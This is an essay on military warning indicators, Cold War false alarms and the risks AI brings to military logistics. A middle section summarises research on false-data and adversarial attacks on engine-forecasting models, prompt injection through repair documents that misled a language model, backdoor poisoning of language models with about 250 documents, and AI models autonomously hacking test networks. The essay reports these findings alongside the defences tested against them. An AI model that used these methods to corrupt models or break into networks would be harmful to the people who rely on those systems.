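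An agent who knew about a US decision to attack would have been the best source. Neither the KGB nor the Stasi, its East German partner, seems to have had one, so both relied on signs that people could see and count. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) sorts these signs into five areas covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. By the mid-1980s the catalogue contained 292 indicators, including an unusually full car park at the White House.

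Many of the others concerned supplies, transport or repairs. The table pairs some of them with ordinary causes, which are illustrative and do not come from the catalogue.

| Sign in the KGB catalogue | A possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|
| A mass campaign for blood donors, especially in suburbs and rural areas | A seasonal shortage |
| Mass flights from the United States to Europe or Asia by C-5A and C-141 transport aircraft | An annual exercise |
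| Large deliveries of bombs, fuel and lubricants to air bases | A wrong demand forecast |
| More military supplies than usual at stations, ports and bases | A delayed train |
| Round-the-clock repairs to warships | A backlog at the dockyard |
| Crews hurrying to finish scheduled maintenance at missile launch pads | An inspection the next day |
| Crews stopping regular maintenance at those launch pads | A change in the maintenance schedule |

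In the last two rows, both faster maintenance and less maintenance counted as signs of attack, so it would have been hard for the United States to look harmless. A force that adopts predictive maintenance could well produce both signs, because it cancels some routine work on parts that are forecast to be sound and hurries other work on parts that are forecast to fail soon.

A long list also produces false alarms by chance. If each of 292 indicators had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any quiet week, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95 per cent of weeks. The KGB therefore needed a rule for how many indicators, or which ones, meant danger. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence in the East German files that the two services had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would predict an attack.

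Some of the indicators the KGB told its officers to watch for suited an older kind of war. Mass slaughter of livestock and large stores of fuel would help a country prepare for a long campaign but not for a surprise missile launch. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that the institute was drawing on Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and on how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare.

### Why officers reported signs they doubted

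From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers had to send alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters then became alarmed and asked for more.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, describes how the London office sent Moscow a news story about a local campaign for blood donors because its instructions asked for evidence of blood drives. In March 1984 Moscow praised the office's report as especially interesting. That month the office also took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer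 sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

Such reports usually reached Moscow with no context and no sources named, so readers there could not easily tell when a reported sign of war had come from a newspaper.

The reports were also weak evidence because each office had to send something every two weeks. An office in a large city can always find something suspicious, so a worrying report would arrive whether or not an attack was coming, and its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. The officers in Moscow who had written the rule were well placed to see this, but they kept praising the results.

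Not everyone complied. Two officers in London told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and their office often missed its deadlines. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, stressed that the services needed to know the real situation and keep checking whether developments amounted to a crisis. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer, Lev Shapkin, told Wolf that the indicators needed revising and worried about being misled by them.

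In July 1984 the KGB created a new RYAN division with 300 posts, 50 of them filled at first. The programme outlasted the tension that had started it, and monthly reports continued until April 1989. In its report for May 1988, the KGB judged US and NATO activity to be "essentially of ordinary character".

### A computer score for Soviet strength

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also describes a KGB computer model called VRYAN, which stands for "surprise nuclear missile attack". RYAN's officers looked for preparations for an attack, while the VRYAN model measured whether the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States to attack. Some sources use the two names interchangeably.

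According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

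The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored Soviet power as a percentage of that. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 its score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the censors removed the words showing who expected this.

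The exact formula is not public. A simple score of this kind would be

score = 100 × Σ w_i s_i ÷ Σ w_i u_i

Here s_i and u_i are Soviet and US strength on factor i, and w_i is the weight of that factor. The weights can matter as much as the data. Suppose the Soviet Union had 80 per cent of US strength in weapons and 20 per cent in technology. If the two factors counted equally, the score would be 50. If technology counted three times as much as weapons, the score would be 35, and the KGB would have to warn the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, even though neither country had changed.

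Errors in support data could have the same effect. Suppose usable military equipment contributed 18 of the 45 points in 1984. If a fault made a third of that equipment look broken, the score would fall to 39. The faulty software update in the earlier example removed about a third of a fleet from the display, but this fault would have to affect equipment across the whole armed forces.

The model's influence is uncertain. The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo every month, and the Advisory Board suspected that a numerical score appealed to leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers. According to a 1988 US intelligence estimate, the results might have added to the KGB's sense of urgency. But the board found no link between the model and military plans, and could not say how much it shaped the Politburo's thinking. The East German files make Soviet computing look less advanced.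 Wolf noted the danger that the Soviets would never carry out their plans for computers, and Schaefer and colleagues describe software problems that apparently remained unsolved.

### How close Able Archer came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The larger series of exercises that autumn had included flights carrying 16,000 US troops to Europe in radio silence, which closely matches one of the indicators in the 1984 catalogue. During Able Archer, some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

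Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier versions of the exercise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that they flew more than 36 intelligence missions, put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended almost all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The exercise began on 7 November, three days after the flights stopped. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct a claim that it began on 2 November, but the Advisory Board thought Soviet officers had expected it to start as early as the 3rd.

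US officers saw some of this activity but did not raise their own alert level, on the advice of Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe. Perroots did not know how worried Soviet officials might be, and the board called his advice fortunate but ill-informed. It concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", although it found the depth of Soviet concern hard to gauge. US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

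In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) rejects the idea that Able Archer nearly led to war. He argues that RYAN was still a research and development project in November 1983 and could not have convinced Soviet leaders that an attack was coming. The link between RYAN and the exercise rests mainly on Gordievsky's memory of urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, and none of the documents he smuggled out shows it. Soviet memoirs describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous moment of the period and do not mention Able Archer.

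Miles also cites a conversation from July 1981 in which Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. Historians who have worked in the archives of former Soviet allies tend to share Miles's doubts. But the most important Russian archives remain closed, so the lack of evidence in the available documents is weaker grounds for doubt than it would be if those archives were open.

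There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet air units prepared for a possible attack, but much weaker evidence that political leaders expected one or considered striking first. The case against RYAN's role is strong but perhaps slightly overstated. Although RYAN's dedicated division did not yet exist, the London office was already under orders to report every two weeks. Able Archer therefore shows that ordinary military activity can match a rival's list of warning signs and coincide with a dangerous alert. The alert ended with the exercise, and the evidence does not establish that the list caused it.

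### Three signs from one plan

Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack next month at 1 per cent. They then see ammunition moving forward, an unusual airlift, and crews repairing vehicles through the night. Each sign is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A 1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 5 for each of the three signs gives odds of 125 to 99, or a chance of about 56 per cent, at which the analysts would probably wake their president.

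The multiplication assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that in a quiet month the appearance of one doesn't change the chance of seeing the others. If one logistics plan caused all three, the second and third signs are no further evidence of attack, so the odds are 5 to 99 and the chance of attack is about 5 per cent.

Suppose each of three signs appears in half of the months before an attack and in a tenth of quiet months. If the signs are independent, all three will appear together in one quiet month in 1,000, or about once every 83 years. If they always appear together because they come from the same plan, all three will appear in one quiet month in ten.

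Even a rare common cause can make the three signs much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose the signs are normally independent, but a fault in the planning software produces all three in one of every 50 quiet months. That is 20 times as often as chance alone would produce them. All three signs are then only about six times as likely before an attack as in a quiet month, and the chance of attack when they appear is about 6 per cent.

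| Assumption | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent signs | 125 | about 56% |
| One plan causes all three | 5 | about 5% |
| Usually independent, with a rare shared fault | about 6 | about 6% |
| One plan causes all three, plus one independent sign | 25 | about 20% |

The signs of a real attack also tend to arrive together, because the attack follows a plan. If all three signs appeared before half of attacks instead of an eighth, the chance in the third row would rise to about 19 per cent. That is still far below 56 per cent, but high enough that analysts should not dismiss linked signs.

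The last row suggests that they should look for signs the logistics plan could not have produced, such as diplomats burning documents, because these are more informative than another convoy.

A shared planning system could easily produce several signs of attack from a single cause. Suppose its software raises the forecast chance of heavy fighting from 2 to 5 per cent. It then recommends more ammunition at the border, books aircraft to carry it, and sends workshops orders to have trucks ready. A foreign analyst sees activity at a depot, an airfield and a repair yard and counts three separate signs, although all of them came from the same change in the forecast.

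Human staffs also produce related signs of military preparation, for example during a large exercise. But separate offices take time to respond to a forecast, and some may question or ignore it. An integrated system can change every order within the same hour. The activity then looks well coordinated, and a rival's analysts may reasonably take that as evidence of a deliberate decision by senior leaders.

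### AI in warning systems

The United States has tested AI for this kind of analysis in its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which US Northern Command began in late 2020. In July 2021 the command's head, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters that the software looked for changes in data from satellites, radars and other sources. He gave the example of tracking the number of cars in a car park, which the KGB had also done at the White House. When the software found a change, it could alert staff to point another sensor at the place. He said this could give leaders days of warning instead of hours or minutes, and that humans still made all the decisions.

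The third experiment, held that month, involved all 11 US combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American forces around the world) and covered logistics under attack. The Pentagon's AI office took over the series in 2023 and expanded it to include data sharing among the services and allies. VanHerck's account describes what the software was meant to do but gives little evidence of how well it worked. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how often the software raised false alarms or missed real preparations.

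US intelligence officers in Afghanistan used a tool called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks on towns. It was trained on past attacks and used information such as weather and news reports. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, wrote in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that by October 2020, attacks that the tool rated 80 to 90 per cent likely, its highest rating, happened about 70 per cent of the time. These probabilities were therefore somewhat too high. Spahr considered the tool about as accurate as human analysts, but much faster.

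Raven Sentry had many past attacks to learn from. A similar tool for predicting wars between major powers would have very few examples, because such wars are so rare. Their rarity also means that most of the tool's alarms would be false, even if it were excellent. If an attack came in one month out of 1,000, and the tool caught 90 per cent of coming attacks and raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of quiet months, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

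Software that counts vehicles in images can also make errors that look like troop movements. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven system did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are probably better, but a system that found 30 of 100 parked tanks in snow and 60 after a thaw would show the count doubling even though no tank had moved.

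Changes in the rival's own software can also make a warning system less reliable. The system learns what is normal from years of supply movements that human staffs planned. If the rival then adopts AI planning, its convoys may leave at different times, use different depots and travel in larger groups, even though its intentions have not changed. This is another case of distribution shift, caused here by a software purchase that the rival may keep secret.

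AI could also reduce false alarms. A program could compare a suspicious airlift with 20 years of exercises in seconds, or detect that three reports all trace back to one newspaper story. Moscow badly needed such a check in 1984, but it would have worked only if the reports identified their sources, and the London cables usually did not.

### When two states' systems react to each other

There is no public case of one state's planning software and another's warning system driving each other towards a crisis. The argument below is an inference from how such systems work, drawing also on one civilian example and the events of the early 1980s.

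Suppose state A sends 100 extra tonnes of supplies to the border by mistake. State B's warning system detects them, and B's planning software sends half a tonne forward for every extra tonne detected. A's systems react to B in the same way. B moves 50 tonnes, A adds 25, B adds 12.5, and the movements shrink towards zero. A ends with about 133 extra tonnes and B with about 67.

In general, if A moves a tonnes for each of B's and B moves b tonnes for each of A's, then A's total is

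100 ÷ (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. If both react at a rate of 0.9, A's total rises to about 526 tonnes. If ab is 1 or more, the build-up continues until somebody intervenes or the trucks run out. Such a high rate is possible. In the earlier border example, the rival's response to 300 extra tonnes led the software to recommend another 600.

Two Amazon booksellers produced this effect in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller's software priced a textbook about flies at 0.998 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's software set its price at 1.27 times the first seller's. Because the product of the two rates was more than 1, the price kept rising, and it reached $23.7 million before somebody corrected it. Armies have far more people between each step, but they are less likely to notice an absurd result, because 526 tonnes of ammunition near a tense border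 does not look obviously wrong.

The reactions would also distort each side's estimate of the other's intentions. When B moves supplies, A's warning system may treat the movement as five times more likely if B is preparing to attack than if it is not. But if B would have responded to A's earlier movement whatever B's plans were, the true likelihood ratio is close to 1. A would then mistake a response to its own error for new evidence that B plans to attack. To avoid this, A's analysts would need to know what their own logistics staff had just done.

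According to Fischer, from February 1981 US bombers flew towards Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment to unsettle Soviet commanders, several times a week during some periods. The KGB launched RYAN that May. Fischer thinks RYAN may have been a response to the flights, but the timing alone does not prove it. Few people in Washington knew about the flights, so US intelligence analysts could not consider them when trying to explain Soviet fears.

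A planning system could leave analysts just as uninformed, even if no one intended to keep the order secret. It might be recorded in a logistics database that intelligence staff never open, among thousands of others issued that day.

Whether the exchange grows depends mostly on how strongly each side reacts, and people can change that. Perroots did so in November 1983 when he advised against answering the Soviet alert, which in the model's terms set the US reaction rate to zero. He could do this because he saw the Soviet activity as something to judge for himself. If software had already begun ordering aircraft to be fuelled and munitions to be moved in response, he would first have had to notice those orders and stop them.

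## How an adversary could corrupt support data

The errors described so far come from software faults, poor records and officers who report what their superiors want to hear. An adversary could also cause errors deliberately, choosing when they appear and whether they make a force look stronger or weaker. There appears to be no public case of an attack on military support AI changing a commander's decision, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, tests of AI hacking and past intrusions into military networks.

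### Four kinds of interference

| Interference | Access the attacker needs | What a commander would see |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor or inventory data | A sensor, the link that carries its readings, or the database that stores them | Plausible figures that do not match the equipment |
| Poisoned training data | The records or documents from which developers will train a model | A model that passes ordinary tests but fails in certain cases |
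| Small input changes that mislead a model | A sensor feed, and usually some knowledge of the model or a similar one | Normal-looking readings and a wrong forecast |
| Loss of the system | The network, its servers or its communications | A blank screen, old figures, or a flood of cases for staff to check |

A false inventory record can mislead both people and AI models. If an intruder adds 200 missiles to a depot's database, a clerk with a spreadsheet and a planning model will both count them. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model, instead exploit a weakness in the model itself. For example, an intruder could change vibration readings so slightly that a mechanic would see nothing odd, but a maintenance model's forecast would change a great deal.

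An attacker can poison training data long before anyone uses the model. Someone who alters repair logs this year may affect a model that developers train next year, when the attacker may no longer need access to the network. But the attacker has little control over the result, because developers may clean the data or train on something else.

An attack that takes the system down is the easiest of these to notice, because a commander with a blank screen knows that information is missing and can send someone to count the trucks.

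No single defence covers all four. Cryptographic signatures on sensor messages can expose changes made in transit, but not tampering with the sensor itself. Protected copies of old records let developers detect later changes. Paper manuals help when the system is down, but not when everyone believes a false figure.

### Experiments on engine data

Most public experiments on attacks against predictive maintenance use C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet engine records that NASA published in 2008. Each record contains readings from 21 sensors on one engine, divided into cycles of about one flight hour. A model takes part of a record as input and predicts the engine's remaining useful life.

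Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, trained three kinds of neural network on these records. They then added false data to 3 of the 21 sensors from the 130th cycle onwards, changing each reading by 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. The typical error rose from 5.4 to 43.8 cycles for the most accurate network, a gated recurrent unit, and from 7.5 to 139 cycles for a convolutional network.

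Such small changes can matter because the signs of wear are also small. Suppose a temperature near 640 degrees rises by only 3 degrees over an engine's life as it wears. A false change of 0.3 degrees is about 0.05 per cent of the reading but a tenth of the rise caused by wear. An alarm that only checks whether the temperature is within its permitted range will not go off.

For one engine, the GRU's forecast jumped to about 200 remaining cycles when the engine had little more than 100 left. A maintainer who trusted this forecast might postpone an urgent repair. The convolutional network's forecast jumped even further, above its initial prediction. Mode and colleagues thought staff would be more likely to notice this, so the larger error could be less dangerous. False data lasting only 20 cycles distorted forecasts for more than 45 cycles, because each forecast depends partly on recent history.

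The study did not test any defences. Mode and Hoque followed it in 2020 with a study of adversarial examples on the same engine data, and again found that every model they tested was vulnerable. In 2021, Basak and colleagues showed that the same pattern of small changes could mislead a model about many engines.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested defences against that fixed pattern, using a long short-term memory network, another type of forecasting model that uses recent history. The false readings lowered the model's forecasts by 65 cycles on average. They made the engine appear to need immediate maintenance in 70 per cent of the cases where it was healthy.

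The table shows how often an attack still caused such a false alarm under each defence. The last column is for an attacker who knew the defence and adapted to it.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | not applicable |
| Train the model on manipulated examples | 4% | 49% |
| Flag unusually uncertain forecasts | 24% | 93% |
| Flag unusual sensor readings | 0% | 50% |
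| Check the forecast against the physics of wear | 1% | 5% |

The physics check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise between repairs and should fall by no more than one cycle for each cycle flown. A forecast that drops from 110 cycles to 45 overnight breaks this rule, even if the sensor readings look normal. The check also sent about 3 per cent of untampered forecasts to a human, which a maintenance office could probably tolerate.

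The check was much less effective against an attacker who shifted the forecast gradually. False alarms reached 64 per cent because it compared each forecast with recent ones that the attacker had already shifted. Resetting the comparison at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48 per cent.

The check also gave the attacker a way to overload the staff. It sends suspicious forecasts to a person, so an attacker can trigger it on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues found that this could push 96 per cent of decisions onto human planners. Nobody would act on a false forecast, but during a mobilisation the planners might not be able to keep up.

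In another test, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made maintenance decisions after reading the forecasts and repair documents. Even with a defensive prompt, false instructions in the documents changed its decision about the urgency of the work in 29 per cent of cases. A simple rule that compared each decision with the forecast cut this to zero. But used alone, the rule raised the success rate of false sensor data from 54 to 88 per cent, because it made the model follow the corrupted forecast in cases where the model would otherwise have ordered an inspection as a precaution.

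That result would matter for AIAM, the US Army's manual-reading tool, if the tool began to forecast failures. A safeguard against false text can make false sensor data more harmful if the safeguard treats the forecast as true.

The experiments differ on whether an attack is more likely to raise or lower a forecast. Mode and colleagues' false data made a worn engine look healthy. In the 2026 study, the attacker could typically lower a forecast by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. An attack on a similar model would mainly make a fleet look weaker than it is and cause needless repairs, which a rival could see.

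### How far simulated engines resemble a fleet

The part of C-MAPSS used for most of these results simulates one operating condition and one type of fault. A military engine's use varies more, from training sorties to combat missions, and mechanics replace some of its parts over time. That variety might make an attack harder to detect or less effective. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the fixed pattern on simulated engines with six operating conditions and two types of fault, it caused false alarms in only 5 per cent of healthy cases. They attributed the low rate to a weak attack, so a stronger one might have caused more false alarms.

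The physics check was also tested on real data from a compressed-air unit on the Porto metro. A basic check that accepted any forecast within a fixed range would have let a hidden attacker cause a false alarm in nearly all healthy cases. The physics check reduced this to 10 per cent. But the data covered only two failures of a single unit, far too few to set the check's sensitivity reliably. The check also flagged 7.5 per cent of honest forecasts, above its target of 5 per cent.

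Neither study accounts for a mechanic who opens the engine and finds it sound. Both assume the attacker already has access, which for Mode and colleagues means a device attached to the aircraft's internal data network. Attaching devices to 100 aircraft would be a huge operation, so an attacker who wanted to change a fleet total would do better to compromise a shared database or a software update. The experiments are good evidence that these forecasting models are fragile, but weak evidence that anyone could use that fragility to mislead a headquarters.

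### Poisoned documents in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few false documents can corrupt a language model even when its training set is huge. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a hidden response called a backdoor.

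About 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt models of every size, but 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

When Souly and colleagues gave existing models further training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger. A military tool with such a backdoor could therefore pass its tests and work well for years before anyone noticed the fault.

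The result has several limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. The researchers did not test whether a similar number of documents could teach a model something subtler, such as understating one unit's spare parts, or whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

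Models such as those in PANDA learn from sensor readings and failure records, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to them. It is more relevant to language models that summarise readiness reports or answer mechanics' questions. Many of these build on commercial models trained on public web pages, which an outsider can edit much more easily than an army's maintenance logs.

### The falling cost of breaking in

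Most of these attacks require somebody to enter a network first, and AI is making that easier. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

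Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-defended military network would be harder to hack. Still, progress has been fast. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

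Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a smaller jump. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Cheaper attacks make more targets worth the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers have long had too few staff to exploit every weakness. A skilled team might not spend a month on a small firm that makes gearbox seals, but the same firm becomes a reasonable target if an attempt costs $50. Criminals and spies are already using AI this way. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness, so ordinary precautions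 should still stop many.

A simulated company network is also more like a military supplier's network than a classified headquarters system. In 2014 a US Senate committee reported that hackers linked to China had entered the networks of contractors for US Transportation Command, which moves American forces, at least 20 times in one year. The command knew of only two of these intrusions. The committee's findings concerned access, not altered data. An intruder who wants to change supply records without anyone noticing must also understand how the records relate to each other, and the AI hacking tests did not measure that.

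### Hidden damage and false confidence

Hidden tampering can lead a state to overestimate its forces. Suppose state B corrupts state A's maintenance data so that worn parts look sound, and A loses 30 per cent of its usable forces without knowing it. In the earlier bargaining example, where the two sides start with equal forces, A still puts its chance of winning a war at 0.50, while B now puts A's chance at about 0.33. The difference of 0.17 is slightly more than the 0.16 at which a peaceful deal stops being possible.

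The damage to A makes B stronger but also makes war harder to avoid, because B cannot easily use its advantage to get a better deal. Revealing the damage would let A repair it.

A hidden 30 per cent loss would need months of missed maintenance that no mechanic noticed, which seems unlikely across a whole force. A 10 per cent loss would leave a difference of only about 0.05, and a deal would still be possible.

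Tampering that makes A's forces look weak could also backfire on B. A might rush parts and mechanics to its air bases, and B's warning analysts, unaware of their own government's secret operation, could report the surge as a sign that A is preparing to attack.

### Discovered tampering

If A discovers the tampering, it has to decide why B did it. Spies enter logistics networks to learn where forces are going, and an attacker preparing for war may enter the same networks in the same way. The two intrusions can look identical until an intruder changes the data.

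Altered records are therefore much stronger evidence of a coming attack than access alone. Suppose A's analysts put the chance of an attack next month at 1 per cent. Suppose also that investigators would find an intruder before 90 per cent of attacks, but also in 60 per cent of quiet months because of ordinary spying. Finding an intruder would then raise the chance of attack to only 1.5 per cent. If investigators would find altered supply records before half of attacks but in only 2 per cent of quiet months, finding them would raise the chance from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent.

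As intrusion gets easier, finding altered records should become less alarming. If criminals and careless spies alter records in 10 per cent of quiet months, the same discovery implies only about a 5 per cent chance of attack. Analysts who rely on their experience from years when intrusions were rarer will overreact.

A crisis prompts security staff to search their networks more thoroughly, which makes them more likely to find an intruder who has been there for years. Unless investigators could establish when the intrusion began, it would seem to have started with the crisis, which could add to the alarm.

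The discovery also casts doubt on records that nobody altered. If investigators find false entries for 20 trucks in a fleet of 400, a commander may no longer trust the records for the other 380. A cautious commander would assume the worst, disperse the equipment known to work and ask for reinforcements. B can see both the dispersal and the call for reinforcements.

In February 2024, US security agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered American infrastructure networks, including transport, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies saw this access alone as preparation to disrupt the networks in a major crisis. China denied involvement. The discovery did not lead to a military confrontation, but it came at a fairly calm time, and the agencies had months to investigate. A government that found altered ammunition records during a mobilisation might have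 only hours to do so.

### Blaming the wrong state

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into many unclassified US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who helped them. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, but the case shows how easily officials in a crisis can suspect the adversary they already face.

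An attacker can also leave false clues. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that seemed to point to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

AI may make it harder to identify who is behind a cyberattack. Investigators identify hackers partly by their tools and habits, and many groups now use the same AI hacking frameworks and cheap open models, according to the British agency's warning. An AI agent that chooses its own route through a network may leave few traces of the people who started it. Investigators can still learn a lot from intercepted messages, payments and human sources, but this often takes months.

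A state might also blame a rival when there was no attack. The faulty software update in the earlier fleet example made nearly a third of the aircraft seem to disappear overnight, which is roughly what sabotage would look like. An officer who correctly ruled out sudden wear could then wrongly conclude that an enemy had corrupted the data.

### What an attacker would gain

One objection is that a sensible government would not want to corrupt a rival's support data. A state that hopes to win a crisis without a war needs its rival to understand the situation and back down. False data might make the rival overconfident or frightened, and the attacker cannot be sure which. The operation could also expose an intrusion that had been supplying intelligence, and continued access to a rival's true readiness figures is probably worth more than falsifying them once.

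This objection is persuasive when both governments want to avoid war, and it may help explain why there is no known case. It is less persuasive once a government has decided to fight, because that government then cares less about how its rival interprets events and could find even a day of confusion over fuel deliveries useful. The objection also doesn't apply to a third state or an armed group that would benefit from a war between the other two.

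Governments also do not always weigh these risks as a whole. A cyber unit may judge an operation by whether it got in and stayed hidden, while the officials who worry about escalation never hear of it.

An intelligence service may enter a rival's logistics network years before a crisis to have the option of disrupting it later. If the rival discovers the intrusion at a tense moment, it may interpret it as preparation for an attack, even if the intruding state never meant to change any records.

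## What past equipment, shipping and maintenance failures show

Ordinary faults have several times left armed forces unsure whether they faced a breakdown or an attack. The faults were in telephone lines, test software, a computer chip, a warehouse and maintenance work. None involved modern AI, but they are the best available evidence of how far a support failure can spread before someone stops it.

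### Backup lines that met at one point

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, warning lights at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, indicated trouble with the radars that scanned the Arctic for Soviet missiles. An enemy might well begin an attack by destroying those radars. The duty officers tried to call Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

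*4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star article (Fryklund, 1962), describes two possible explanations for the loss of contact, a Soviet attack and equipment failure. An attack seemed unlikely because intelligence agencies had seen no Soviet preparations for one, even though the Berlin crisis was at its height. Equipment failure also seemed implausible, because the links had so many backup circuits that in theory they could not all fail at once. Without waiting to find out the cause, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to its runway. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes, but SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Within 12½ minutes of the order, half of SAC's bomber force was ready to take off. Power then sent the bombers back.

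The backup lines all ran through one place, and the fault occurred there. If three separate lines each fail on one day in 100, all three will fail together on one day in a million. If they share a switch that fails on one day in 1,000, they will fail together about 1,000 times as often, and adding a fourth line through the same switch would not help. An officer who believed the lines were separate would therefore have had good reason to suspect an attack when all of them failed.

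Accounts differ on how the alert ended. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames a telephone company's switch in Colorado and says a US bomber averted a response by contacting one of the radar sites directly. Fryklund does not mention the bomber. He reports that planes would have turned back after take-off unless they received a further order, which left at least two hours for checks. His Pentagon sources had kept the incident secret for four months and wanted to reassure the public. But if the planes did need a further order, the bomber's call may have stopped them from taking off rather than prevented a war.

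### Test data on live screens

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, showed a huge Soviet missile attack. So did screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre. All of them were displaying data from NORAD's computer, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that seeing the attack in several places still made a local glitch seem unlikely, and that its pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

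The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, quotes Robert Gates's account of what happened in Washington. William Odom, a military assistant, called President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report some 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Meanwhile, NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

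Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They firmly rejected the warning in less than six minutes, according to Brown, or eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

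Software that simulated an attack was being tested on NORAD's operational computer system, the 427M, and its output somehow reached the live display. Early press reports mistakenly said that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, they paid $16 million for a separate test site. In March 1980, after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure or say whether a person or the computer had caused it.

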